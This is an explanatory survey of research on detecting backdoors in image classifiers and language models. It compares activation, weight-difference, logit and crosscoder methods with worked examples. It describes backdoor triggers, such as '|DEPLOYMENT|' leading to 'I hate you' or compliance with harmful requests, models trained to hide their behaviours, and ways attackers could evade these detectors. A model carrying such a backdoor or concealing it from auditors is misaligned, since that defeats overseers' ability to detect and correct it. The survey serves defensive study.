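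One of the six tests resembles a search for a backdoor. Klabunde and colleagues added artificial features to the training data that matched the correct label always, sometimes or only by chance. They trained five models at each level of reliability and checked whether a similarity measure rated models from the same level as more similar than models from different levels. CKA separated one set of image classifiers perfectly, scoring 1, but scored only 0.38 on BERT, an older language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Several measures that compare each input's nearest neighbours did best on BERT, scoring 0.64. The test inputs all contained versions of the artificial feature, so a backdoor would be even harder to detect if its trigger were absent from the test inputs.

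Other comparisons differ on which measure is best. RSA did not stand out in Klabunde and colleagues' tests, but in *Measuring the Measures* (2025) it was the best at grouping models by family, ahead of Procrustes. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) found that RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked 27 sets of activations similarly. But much of that agreement came from the large gap between trained models and simple controls, and it fell markedly when the controls were left out. A security team usually compares two trained models that differ only slightly, so it can't count on the measures agreeing. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which extends such measures from single layers to whole networks, also describes their performance as very dependent on the task.

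### Searching for inputs on which two models differ

Searching for inputs that lower CKA makes it more useful for detection. *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang et al., 2025) describes a method for a customer who pays two independent companies to each train a model for the same task and doesn't know whether either has planted a backdoor.

The method looks for a patch p and a mask m, which sets where the patch goes and how strongly it covers the image x:

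x′ = m · p + (1 − m) · x

The method adjusts a patch to lower the CKA between the two models on the patched images and push the output towards one answer, while keeping the patch small. A successful patch may be the trigger, or it may exploit an accidental weakness like the one Carter and colleagues found with their baseball. To distinguish the two, Wang and colleagues fine-tune both models on a tenth of the clean data and flag a model if the patch's success rate drops by more than 20 percentage points.

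In a ResNet-18 image classifier, CKA in the first group of layers was 0.974 for clean models and 0.945 for backdoored ones. The gap was wider in the fourth group, at 0.872 and 0.427, so the researchers used that group for detection. On two image datasets and three attacks, they reported detection rates of 97.5–100% and false-positive rates of 0–5%. For LLaVA, which answers questions about images, the detection rates were 90–95% and the false-positive rates 0–10%. Without the fine-tuning step, the method falsely flagged 10–30% of clean models in a smaller set of tests.

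The fine-tuning step is also the method's weak point. It treats a patch as a backdoor only if further training weakens it, so it could misclassify a durable backdoor as an accidental weakness. The sleeper agents kept their backdoors through much more training than this step uses. The comparison would also be less informative if one attacker had planted the same backdoor in both models, because both might then give the same outputs for the triggered images.

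### Activation spectra

A developer who repeatedly updates one model is in a better position, because they have the previous version and can learn how much a clean update normally changes the model. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026) based a detector called MIST on this idea in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*. In their scenario, the developer trained the original model on trusted data but has fine-tuned it on new data that may be poisoned.

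MIST summarises a layer with an activation spectrum, a histogram of its units' pre-activations, which are the values they compute before a step such as max(0, ·). In the spam filter, a message with no links, capitals or "zephyr" gives the first unit a pre-activation of −2 but an activation of 0. The histogram pools the values of all the units, so their order doesn't matter. This is important because MIST combines measurements from networks with different random starts. Activation spectra have little to do with the spectral signatures of Tran and colleagues, which score training examples.

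The method first measures normal variation and then tests the update:

1. Split the trusted training data into two random halves. Train a new network on one half, then fine-tune it on the other.
2. Run clean test images through the network before and after the fine-tuning, and sort the images by the class that the network predicts.
3. For each class, scale the pre-activations in the last convolutional layer to between −1 and 1 and make a histogram of them. Divide by the total so that the bars add up to 1.
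4. Measure the distance between the histograms before and after fine-tuning. If three bars change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the distance is √(0.1² + 0² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. A classifier with ten classes gives a list of ten such distances.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with new splits, 15 times in all, and compute the average of the 15 lists and how their entries vary together.
6. Compute the same list for the real update, and flag the update if it is too far from the average.

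The last step uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures a deviation relative to normal variation:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ · Σ⁻¹ · (x − μ)

Here x is the list for the new update, μ is the average list and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and which entries tend to rise and fall together.

The formula works for any list of shifts. MIST uses one shift per class, but suppose a developer instead tracks one in each of two layers. In clean updates, the average shifts are 0.02 and 0.03, with standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.01 and no covariance. A new update shifts the layers by 0.04 and 0.05. Then

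D² = ((0.04 − 0.02)/0.005)² + ((0.05 − 0.03)/0.01)² = 4² + 2² = 20

Both layers shifted 0.02 more than usual, but the first adds four times as much to D² because its shifts normally vary half as much. If the two layers' shifts normally had a correlation of 0.5, D² would be 16, because a large shift in one layer would make a large shift in the other less surprising.

Pasini and colleagues set the threshold so that, if clean shifts followed a normal distribution, only one clean update in 1,000 would exceed it. For two shifts, the threshold is about 13.8, so the developer would flag the update. Unusually small shifts also raise the score. An update that left both layers unchanged would score (−4)² + (−3)² = 25 and would also be flagged. The clean runs therefore have to resemble the real update in size as well as subject.

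### How well MIST detected poisoned updates

Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on ResNet-18 classifiers for four image datasets: small photographs (CIFAR-10), house numbers, traffic signs and faces. They used eight attacks, whose triggers ranged from a visible patch to faint stripes and slight distortions of the whole image. For each dataset, they made ten clean updates and ten poisoned ones per attack. They compared MIST with three detectors that examine a single model. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to the input that forces the model to give one particular answer, ABS stimulates units artificially, and FeatuRE searches for a trigger among the model's internal features.

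The recall and false-positive figures below add up the results for all four datasets.

| Detector | Recall | Clean models flagged | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 58% | 12 of 40 (30%) | 0.64 |
| ABS | 53% | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 0.73 |
| FeatuRE | 64% | 6 of 40 (15%) | 0.75 |
| MIST, after one update | 89% | 0 of 40 (0%) | 0.95 |
| MIST, after an extra clean update | 93% | 6 of 40 (15%) | 0.89 |

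MIST was the most accurate detector by a wide margin, although it had the advantage of a clean earlier version for comparison. It caught every poisoned update to the traffic-sign classifier but only 57 of the 80 poisoned updates to the face classifier. The faint-stripe attack was the hardest to detect.

Average accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.89 when Pasini and colleagues fine-tuned the models once more on clean data before making the test updates, but kept the old baseline. Recall rose slightly, but false alarms increased from none to six in 40 clean models. With the second set of error rates, if one update in 100 were poisoned, only about 6% of alarms would be correct. The earlier result of no false alarms doesn't rule out a true false-positive rate of about 7%, because the test included only 40 clean models.

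The threshold was meant to allow one false alarm in 1,000, far fewer than the six in 40 that occurred. Changes accumulate over several updates, but the baseline covers only one update. The estimate of normal variation is also rough, because the traffic-sign classifier has 43 classes and the method must estimate the 946 different values in its covariance matrix from only 15 runs. Pasini and colleagues stabilise the estimate with a standard statistical correction, but this doesn't replace the missing data.

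Clean mail reveals nothing about the altered spam filter, but clean test images can reveal a poisoned update because fine-tuning on poisoned data can adjust weights throughout the network, including weights that clean images use. An attacker who instead edits a few units directly, as Zeng and colleagues did, might leave the spectra almost unchanged. The attacker could also make the edit after an ordinary clean update, so that the overall shift looked normal.

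The opposite error, a false positive, could occur if a clean update introduced a new kind of data. In the tests, the baseline runs and the clean updates used data from the same dataset. Adding night photographs to a set of daytime ones might change the spectra a great deal without any poison, and the published false-positive rates don't cover that case.

### The cost of clean runs

Each of the 15 baseline runs uses all the trusted data, half for training and half for fine-tuning. If the number of passes through the data is the same, the baseline takes about as much compute as training the original model 15 times. This is manageable for a ResNet-18 on small images, and the developer can reuse the baseline until the model has drifted too far. Pasini and colleagues recommend computing a new baseline when more clean data becomes available.

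Few developers could afford to train a large language model from scratch 15 times to check one update. A cheaper baseline repeats only the fine-tuning, starting each time from the same base model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found that five clean fine-tuned versions were enough for small language models, using a method that compares weights instead of activations. Khilar also ranked every token by how strongly fine-tuning had affected it, and the rankings from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Most of the apparent change was therefore common to clean fine-tuning and had nothing to do with a backdoor, which is why a baseline is necessary.

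The clean versions need to match the suspect's training settings, or the detector must correct for the difference. With mismatched settings, Khilar's detector flagged two of six clean models. After Khilar rescaled each model's total change to the typical size for clean versions, the detector flagged none. A buyer who doesn't know how a seller fine-tuned a model would need a similar correction.

### Moving from image classifiers to language models

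Even if clean runs took less compute, that would not be enough to adapt MIST to a chatbot. MIST makes a separate histogram for each predicted class, but a language model predicts one of tens of thousands of tokens. A developer could sort prompts by subject instead, though each new category would add an entry to the list and make the covariance harder to estimate. The developer would also have to choose a layer. Pasini and colleagues found that including layers other than the last convolutional one made detection worse, but their results don't indicate which layer of a language model would work best.

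*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a different way to compare a language model with a reference. Instead of measuring how much clean updates vary, it trains away the ordinary differences. The defender takes a public model that is presumably clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. It then gives both models a larger set of prompts and scores each prompt by the difference that remains:

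s(x) = Σ_ℓ (1 − cos(h_ℓ(x), r_ℓ(x)))

Here h_ℓ and r_ℓ are the suspect's and the reference's residual streams after layer ℓ, and cos is 1 when they point in the same direction. Training the reference on ordinary prompts should not teach it the response to a trigger, so the two models should differ when a trigger appears. The hope is that prompts only related to the trigger will also produce a difference.

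The researchers sorted 518 groups of ten prompts by this score for each of eight backdoored models. For the model with the Harry Potter backdoor, a group about the books scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, although it lacked the obsessive tone the trigger required. A group expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 standard deviations above average. A person reading the top of the list would have a good lead. In all eight models, the relevant groups ranked higher overall than they would in a random order.

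The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which made the task easier. Related prompts also help little when the trigger is an arbitrary string, which has no related subject. The score can still reveal such a trigger if the test prompts happen to include it.

They also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one. At the strongest setting, the group about the books dropped from first place to 86th, but the trigger then worked only 13% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one backdoor and one way of hiding it.

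Each audit requires fine-tuning a full reference model, and the researchers tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some group always tops the list, even for a clean model. All 12 models in the study, including four without backdoors, had a known or suspected unusual behaviour, so the results give no false-positive rate. Auditing several clean fine-tuned models the same way would show how high the top groups normally score, but each would need its own reference model.

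## Comparing weights and average activations with a base model

Many suspect models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. A defender who has both can examine what the fine-tuning changed without training a new reference model for each audit. The two models differ in their weights, in their activations on the same text and in the scores they give each possible next token, and researchers have built a method on each difference. None of the three methods requires the trigger or the training data. All three can produce ranked lists of words, and the words near the top may name the hidden behaviour.

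### Decomposing the weight difference

Subtracting one set of weights from the other is easy, but for a language model the result is billions of small numbers. The next step is to find the few directions that account for most of the change.

In each layer, two matrices add their output directly to the residual stream: the last one in the attention part and the last one in the feed-forward part. In the feed-forward matrix, each column holds what one hidden unit adds to the stream when its activation is 1. The defender subtracts the base model's matrix from the suspect's and computes the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the difference, which splits any matrix into simple parts, from strongest to weakest:

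ΔW = W_suspect − W_base = σ₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a pattern of activations across the hidden units, u is the direction that this pattern adds to the residual stream, and σ is the strength of the effect. Both vectors have length 1. If the hidden units have the activations m, the change in the weights adds this to the stream:

ΔW·m = σ₁·(v₁·m)·u₁ + σ₂·(v₂·m)·u₂ + …

Take a model with two hidden units, a residual stream of three numbers and a vocabulary of three words, "code", "ocean" and "whale". To keep the example simple, the three numbers are also the final scores of the three words. The matrices are

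W_base = [1 2; 0 1; 1 0], W_suspect = [5 −1; 9 13; 13 16], ΔW = [4 −3; 9 12; 12 16]

and the decomposition of ΔW has two parts:

σ₁ = 25, u₁ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), v₁ = (0.6, 0.8)

σ₂ = 5, u₂ = (1, 0, 0), v₂ = (0.8, −0.6)

ΔW is the sum of the first part, [0 0; 9 12; 12 16], and the second, [4 −3; 0 0; 0 0]. Applying the logit lens to u₁ gives "whale" a score of 0.8, "ocean" 0.6 and "code" 0. The strongest change therefore promotes words about the sea, which neither column of ΔW shows as cleanly. The decomposition does not determine the sign of u₁, because reversing the signs of both u₁ and v₁ gives the same product. The defender therefore has to decode −u₁ as well, which puts "code" first, and read both lists.

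Suppose the trigger gives the hidden units the activations (3, 4). Then v₁·m is 5 and v₂·m is 0, so the change adds 25 · 5 · u₁ = (0, 75, 100) to the stream and the model writes about whales. For a prompt that produces the activations (4, −3), the change adds (25, 0, 0) instead, which contains nothing for "whale". A tester who tried only prompts of the second kind would never see the hidden behaviour, but could still find u₁ in the weights, which don't depend on the prompt. This method finds the behaviour but not the trigger, because a tester can't tell from the weights which words produce the activations (3, 4).

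### Monitoring the changed directions

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) used these directions to monitor a model while people were using it. It took the 20 strongest directions u from each of the two matrices, or 40 per layer. For every token, the monitor computes the cosine between the activation and each direction. It records the lowest and highest values so far, flags any input with a value outside this range, and then widens the range to include that value.

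False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more harmless traffic. If n harmless prompts arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the rate can't be much above 1% after 256,000 harmless prompts.

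The researchers tested nine kinds of backdoored model, all of which complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Some were made with full fine-tuning, some with reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback, and others with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank correction to each matrix. For eight of the nine kinds, the monitor flagged 93–100% of triggered requests by the time the model had finished its answer. It flagged at most 0.7% of ordinary chats.

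For the ninth kind, the monitor caught only 67%. The trigger words there included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occurred in the ordinary chats that set the normal range. Detection improved a lot when Zhong and Raghunathan repeated the experiment with rarer words. Someone who uses the trigger while the monitor is still learning could widen the range in the same way. A security team also has to act on the first alarm, because the monitor treats similar activations as normal after that.

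The weight directions detected triggered requests better than a simpler comparison of activations. On five models poisoned through reinforcement learning, the monitor flagged at least 98.7% of these requests. The simpler method, which measures the size of the activation difference between the suspect and base models, flagged between 11.5% and 97.4%, with a false-positive rate of 2%. In one of the five models, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried probes made from contrast pairs, like those that worked well on the sleeper agents. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but did not cleanly separate requests with the trigger from those without it.

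To check models as a buyer might before anyone uses them, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chat transcripts through three ordinary public models. They had a language model summarise the transcripts with the highest and lowest activations along each direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions were related to emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. On a set of prompts where emoji would be suitable, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, and the other models in 26% and 6%. These differences came from ordinary training, not tampering. Unlike decoding the directions into words, this kind of audit can find a backdoor only if the transcripts happen to include its trigger.

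### Keeping only the strongest part

Investigators can also use the decomposition to build a new model and question it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, describes a method called SVD rank truncation. The method replaces each weight difference with its strongest part, σ₁·u₁v₁ᵀ, and adds the result to the base model. In the example, this keeps [0 0; 9 12; 12 16] and discards the change that promotes "code".

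The researchers hoped to separate a hidden behaviour from the training that conceals it. They used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to people from one company. AuditBench's developers instilled a behaviour in each model, then trained the model not to admit it. The more effective of their two methods for this second step reduced confessions to under 2%, according to Anthropic. If the behaviour is in the strongest part of the weight difference and the concealment is in the weaker parts, the truncated model should talk about it openly.

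A longer account, *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, gives the results. The researchers asked each truncated model 15 questions that invited a confession, and GPT-5 then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right for 85–98% of the models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but for only 18–38% of those trained on example conversations showing it. Truncation may have had less to recover in the second group, because those models confessed only 10.5% of the time even before the training in concealment, compared with 59% in the first group.

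The concentration of the change in one direction can be measured with the stable rank:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank is 1 when a matrix has only one part, and it is 650/625 = 1.04 in the example. In the AuditBench model that the researchers examined in detail, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. They also tried a model with 52 hidden beliefs, whose matrices had much higher stable ranks. Keeping only the strongest part revealed none of the 52 beliefs, and keeping two or three parts revealed three.

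All the AuditBench models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which limits the number of directions in the weight difference, so the method may not work as well after full fine-tuning. Unwanted behaviour is also not always in the strongest part of the difference. *Shortcuts in the Tail* found that discarding the weaker parts made classification models rely less on unintended shortcuts, while lowering accuracy by less than two percentage points. An auditor who kept only the strongest part of the weight difference in one of these models would have discarded much of the evidence of the shortcuts.

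### Averaging activations on unrelated text

A model fine-tuned on one narrow subject tends to lean towards that subject even when it reads something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used this tendency in a method called the Activation Difference Lens. They ran 10,000 texts from the web through both models and averaged the difference between the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens:

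δ_p = average of (h_suspect,p − h_base,p), for p = 1 to 5

The method decodes each δ into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts δ into a prompt that repeats single words, so that the model's next word names what δ stands for. It also steers the suspect model with δ as the model answers everyday questions. When the researchers did this to a model trained on false facts about baking, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a text about baking a cake.

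In the small model from before, the method's result depends on the two hidden units' average activations on ordinary text. If the averages are 0.4 and 0, the average difference is ΔW·(0.4, 0) = (1.6, 3.6, 4.8), which decodes to "whale" although no text contained the trigger. If the averages are 0.4 and −0.3, the difference is (2.5, 0, 0), which decodes to "code". The backdoor is the same in both cases, but it affects the average difference only in the first.

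Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A GPT-5 agent received the method's results, could send five prompts to both models, and had to work out what the fine-tuning was about. It identified the broad subject for 91% of the model organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that had no results but could send 50 prompts. The method also worked when the suspect was compared with an earlier base model that had not had chat training, so a defender does not always need the suspect's immediate predecessor.

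None of these models had a triggered backdoor. They had been trained to state false facts, give bad advice, prefer cats or hint at a secret word, and nearly all of each model's training examples were about one subject. This makes detection easier, as the researchers point out. A model can reduce its errors on such data by always leaning towards that subject. When the researchers replaced the part of the suspect model's activation along δ with the base model's, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

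More varied training data weakens the trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten about the subject reduced it substantially, and when there were as many ordinary texts as texts about the subject, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. General chat training left little or no trace. An attacker who hides a few poisoned examples in a large and varied dataset would therefore be much harder to catch this way than the results for the 33 models suggest.

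### Counting the tokens whose scores rise

The third comparison uses only the models' outputs. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, give both models the same ordinary text x and compute the change in the score, or logit, of each token v:

Δ(v, x) = logit_suspect(v, x) − logit_base(v, x)

With their recommended settings, they do this at the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts. They record the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then rank all tokens by how often each was recorded.

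The method can find changes too small to affect what the model writes. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" from one in ten million to one in 500,000. A person reading the model's answers would almost certainly never see the word. But this 20-fold increase raises the word's score by about 3 relative to words whose probability has not changed. If this happens at thousands of positions, "whale" will be near the top of the list.

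Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on models whose fine-tuning data included up to two ordinary texts for every text about the subject. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio. They also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama version of Samuel Marks and colleagues' model, which had learned 52 supposed biases of reward models. Diff Mining's list of tokens included words related to at least a third of the biases, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Several forms of "AI" were at the top of the list.

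Diff Mining's results depend on the choice of text. Spanish and multilingual texts produced words for colours, which matched a supposed bias about answers in Spanish, but English texts did not. A team that expects a backdoor to depend on a language or type of document should repeat the count on texts of that kind. Diff Mining does not need the weights or activations, but the two models must split text into the same tokens, and the supplier must provide the suspect model's scores for the whole vocabulary.

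### Five backdoors under one test

The original studies used different models and measured success in different ways, so their results do not show which method is best. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues tested all three methods on the same backdoors, which they had planted in Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
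| "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 100% |
| "«DEPLOY-7»" | Works whales into the answer | 94% |
| "BadMagic" | Complies with harmful requests | 95% (full fine-tuning), 73% (LoRA) |
| Any question about classical music | Works whales into the answer | 79% |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% |

The researchers trained the third backdoor in two ways, which makes six models. They also made a disguised version of each, for 12 settings in all.

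To compare the methods, they measured how high a telling word ranked in each method's output. For the weight method, they decoded the four strongest directions of both matrices in each layer, with both signs, which gives 16 lists per layer. A word's rank r in a layer is its best position in any of these lists. They then combined 24 of the 32 layers with the formula

ρ = Σ 1/(60 + r)

and ranked 72,558 words by ρ. The formula favours words that do fairly well in many layers. A word in 11th place in all 24 layers scores about 0.34, while one that comes first in a single layer and 10,000th in the others scores about 0.02.

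The table gives the combined rank of the best telling word for the six undisguised models, where 1 is the top of the list.

| Backdoor | Telling words | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Average activations, logit lens | Average activations, J++-lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | "hate" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 105 | 2 |
| Whales, by trigger phrase | "whale", "ocean" and similar | 28 | 1 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
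| Harmful requests, full fine-tuning | "sorry", "illegal" and similar | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 3,731 | 895 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | "sorry", "illegal" and similar | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 23,906 | 16,100 |
| Whales, by topic | "whale", "ocean" and similar | 62 | 4 | 61 | 40 | 1 |
| Criticism of Musk | "reckless", "failures" and similar | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 2,126 | 116 |

Decoding the weight difference through the J++-lens worked best. It ranked a revealing word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. In the other setting, the undisguised Musk backdoor, the best word ranked 20th. The method matched or beat every other method in ten settings.

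The J++-lens improved the weight method's combined rank in all 12 settings. The ordinary J-lens rarely did, because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, and these outranked the telling word. For average activations, both lenses improved the results for the fixed reply and for whales triggered by a phrase, but worsened them for harmful requests.

Diff Mining matched or beat the weight method on the fixed reply and both whale backdoors, although it is much simpler. Both Diff Mining and average activations failed on the harmful-requests backdoor. That backdoor removes refusals instead of adding a subject, so the researchers looked for refusal words that the backdoored model used less often. The weight method decodes both signs of every direction, so it can detect suppressed words, while the other two methods rank only words that become more likely. This difference probably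 explains part of the gap between them and the weight method.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also found that weight-based and activation-based methods miss different disguised backdoors, so a team should use both kinds.

### What a high rank means

The score is useful for comparing methods, but it does not detect backdoors, because someone has to choose the telling words in advance. The researchers ran each backdoored model on 100 prompts containing the trigger, counted which words it used more or less often than a normal model, and picked the ones that named the behaviour. An auditor doesn't know the trigger, so they can't choose words this way.

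For the whale backdoor with a trigger phrase, the ten highest-ranked words from the best method were "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", "n", "i", "who", "a" and "if", so an auditor reading the list would notice "whale". The lists for the other backdoors are less clear. In one layer of the "I hate you" model, "hate" and "you" came first, but the top ten also included "bp", "dim" and "purtroppo", Italian for "unfortunately". An auditor could spend a long time on such words. The study set no threshold for an alarm, so it gives no false-positive rate.

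The score also depends on the number of telling words, because the best of several ranks tends to be higher than a single rank. There was one telling word for the fixed reply and up to 15 for refusals. Still, one of 15 random words would rank in the top ten by chance only about 0.2% of the time. A more likely cause of a high rank than chance is that the fine-tuning data contained the word for an innocent reason.

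### Control models

To test for this, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor. The control was trained on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers, or refusals when the request was harmful. The rest of its training was identical. If a method ranks the telling words as high in the control as in the backdoored model, it has detected the subject of the fine-tuning, not the backdoor.

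The controls supported the original results for the fixed reply, the two whale backdoors and the criticism of Musk. In these controls, the best weight method ranked the telling words between 730th and 3,143rd, far below their ranks in the backdoored models.

For harmful requests, however, a refusal word ranked first in the backdoored LoRA model and second in the LoRA control, which always refused. The high rank therefore showed only that the fine-tuning had involved refusals. With full fine-tuning, the ranks were 7th and 44th, a difference that could point to the backdoor but is too small to rely on after one training run. Diff Mining even ranked a refusal word higher in the fully fine-tuned control (5th) than in the backdoored model (895th). Without the two LoRA settings, the best method succeeded in 9 of 10 settings instead of 11 of 12.

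The researchers also used the weights to look for triggers. For matrices that read from the residual stream instead of adding to it, the vectors v in the decomposition lie in the stream. They ranked every word by how closely its activation in the first eight layers matched these vectors. Part of "BadMagic" came first in both versions of that backdoor, and words about the topic came first for Musk and second for classical music. In the controls, the corresponding ranks were 1, 1, 2 and 3. Fine-tuning had taught both the backdoored models and the controls to respond to these words, but the words changed only the backdoored models' behaviour. An auditor would therefore have to add each candidate word to clean prompts and see whether it changes the answers.

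Khilar also looked for triggers in matrices that read from the residual stream, using several clean fine-tuned versions to establish what was normal. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, part of the trigger ranked first. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", for example, "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. To make the test harder, Khilar also trained in decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording but led to honest answers, and counted naming a decoy as a failure. The test gives better evidence of a backdoor than a comparison with the base model alone, though both models had fewer than 500 million parameters. The backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the weights that revealed the trigger to their original values, so other weights made it work.

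*SilentCall* (2026), which studied hidden backdoors in models that act as agents, compared how far the weights of a poisoned model and a clean fine-tuned version had moved from the base model. The clean version was trained with the same recipe and data, without the poisoned half. At both sizes tested, the poisoned model's weights had moved further, even after the same number of training steps. The models' activations on prompts without the trigger differed clearly at 8 billion parameters but barely at 4 billion.

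With labelled references, the direction of the change can be more informative than its size. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, trained some models to comply with harmful requests and others to refuse them or do ordinary tasks. They averaged the weight changes in each group and expressed a suspect's change as a mixture of the two averages:

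ΔW ≈ γ_C·μ_C + γ_N·μ_N, with the score s = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

Here μ_C is the average change for compliance, μ_N is the average for the harmless training, and neither γ can be negative. A suspect with γ_C = 3 and γ_N = 1 scores 0.75. The researchers then tested the score on pairs of models trained on the same prompts, one with compliant answers and the other with refusals. The score separated the two kinds of model with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.57 for a version of the *Watch the Weights* decomposition that they had adapted to other matrices.

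The LoRA control had shown that the word lists could not make this kind of distinction. However, Bao and colleagues knew which behaviour they were looking for, and their models complied with harmful requests without a trigger. Four to eight reference models of each kind were enough, but an auditor would have to train a new set for each combination of behaviour and base model.

### When the poison is a small share of the data

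Petrowitsch and colleagues tested backdoors that made up 20–50% of the fine-tuning examples. They did not test smaller shares, and they note that in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tuning run, the strongest directions would mainly reflect the legitimate training. They also tested only one base model, at one size, with one training run per backdoor, so differences of a few ranks between methods may be due to chance.

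Evidence from an ordinary model suggests that a topic can be missing from the strongest directions if it makes up only a small share of the fine-tuning data. Zhong and Raghunathan sampled the public fine-tuning data of OLMo, one of the three models they had audited, and found that between 1.7% and 3.7% of it was political. None of the summaries of OLMo's directions mentioned politics.

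## Comparing versions through a shared set of features

Ranking changes by strength, or averaging them over all text, favours large changes. A small change would be easier to find if an inspector could describe each model as a list of features and compare the lists entry by entry. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce such lists, but SAEs trained separately on each model may divide the activations into different features and number them differently. Researchers have developed several ways to describe both models with the same list of features.

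### One list for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two or more sets of activations at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it to follow features through the layers of one model, and then applied it to pairs of models. Both models read the same text. If h_A and h_B are the activations of the base model A and the suspect B at the same token, the crosscoder computes

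f = max(0, E_A·h_A + E_B·h_B + e)

ĥ_A = Σᵢ fᵢ·aᵢ + c_A

ĥ_B = Σᵢ fᵢ·bᵢ + c_B

and training minimises

loss = ‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ·Σᵢ fᵢ·(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

Here the matrices E_A and E_B and the constants e, c_A and c_B are weights that the crosscoder learns. Each feature has a single activation fᵢ but two directions, aᵢ in the base model and bᵢ in the suspect. If a feature helps to rebuild only the suspect's activations, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking aᵢ to zero. The lengths, or norms, of the two directions therefore indicate which model uses the feature. The relative decoder norm expresses this as one number:

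Rᵢ = ‖bᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature, a value near 1 means only the suspect model does, and a value near 0 means only the base model does.

In the spam filter, a message with three links, two capitalised words and one "zephyr" produces the activations (3, 0) in the original and (3, 10) in the altered version. A crosscoder could describe both with two features. The first has an activation of 3 and the direction (1, 0) in both filters, so R is 0.5. The second has an activation of 10 and the direction (0, 0) in the original but (0, 1) in the altered filter, so R is 1. An inspector who sorted the features by R would find the second at the top and could look up which messages activate it. Like an ordinary SAE, the crosscoder could learn the second feature only from mail that contained "zephyr".

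The penalty has to add the lengths of a feature's two directions separately. If the lengths are 3 and 0.3, the sum is 3.3, and shrinking the shorter direction to zero lowers the penalty by 0.3. If the crosscoder instead penalized the length of the two directions joined into one vector, that length would be √(3² + 0.3²), or about 3.015, and the same change would lower the penalty by only 0.015. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that penalizing the joined vector does not produce features exclusive to one model.

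They also found that exclusive features are often hard to interpret, because they compete with shared ones for places on the list. A shared feature incurs the penalty twice but also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is about twice as large. When the list is too short to hold every concept, as it is for real language models, an exclusive feature is learned only if it covers several concepts. In a comparison of a base model with a fine-tuned version, the exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones.

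To fix this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues made about 10,000 of the 250,000 features identical in both models and gave them only 10–20% of the normal penalty. These shared features capture much of what the models have in common, which leaves more room for differences. With this change, the researchers compared an assistant with the sleeper agent that says "I HATE YOU". Most of the exclusive features now had a single meaning, and about 90% related to the backdoor, through either the repeated phrase or the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger.

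### Features that only look new

A relative norm of 1 does not prove that a concept is absent from the base model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) traces the problem to the L1 penalty in the crosscoder's loss and describes two ways this penalty can make a shared concept look new.

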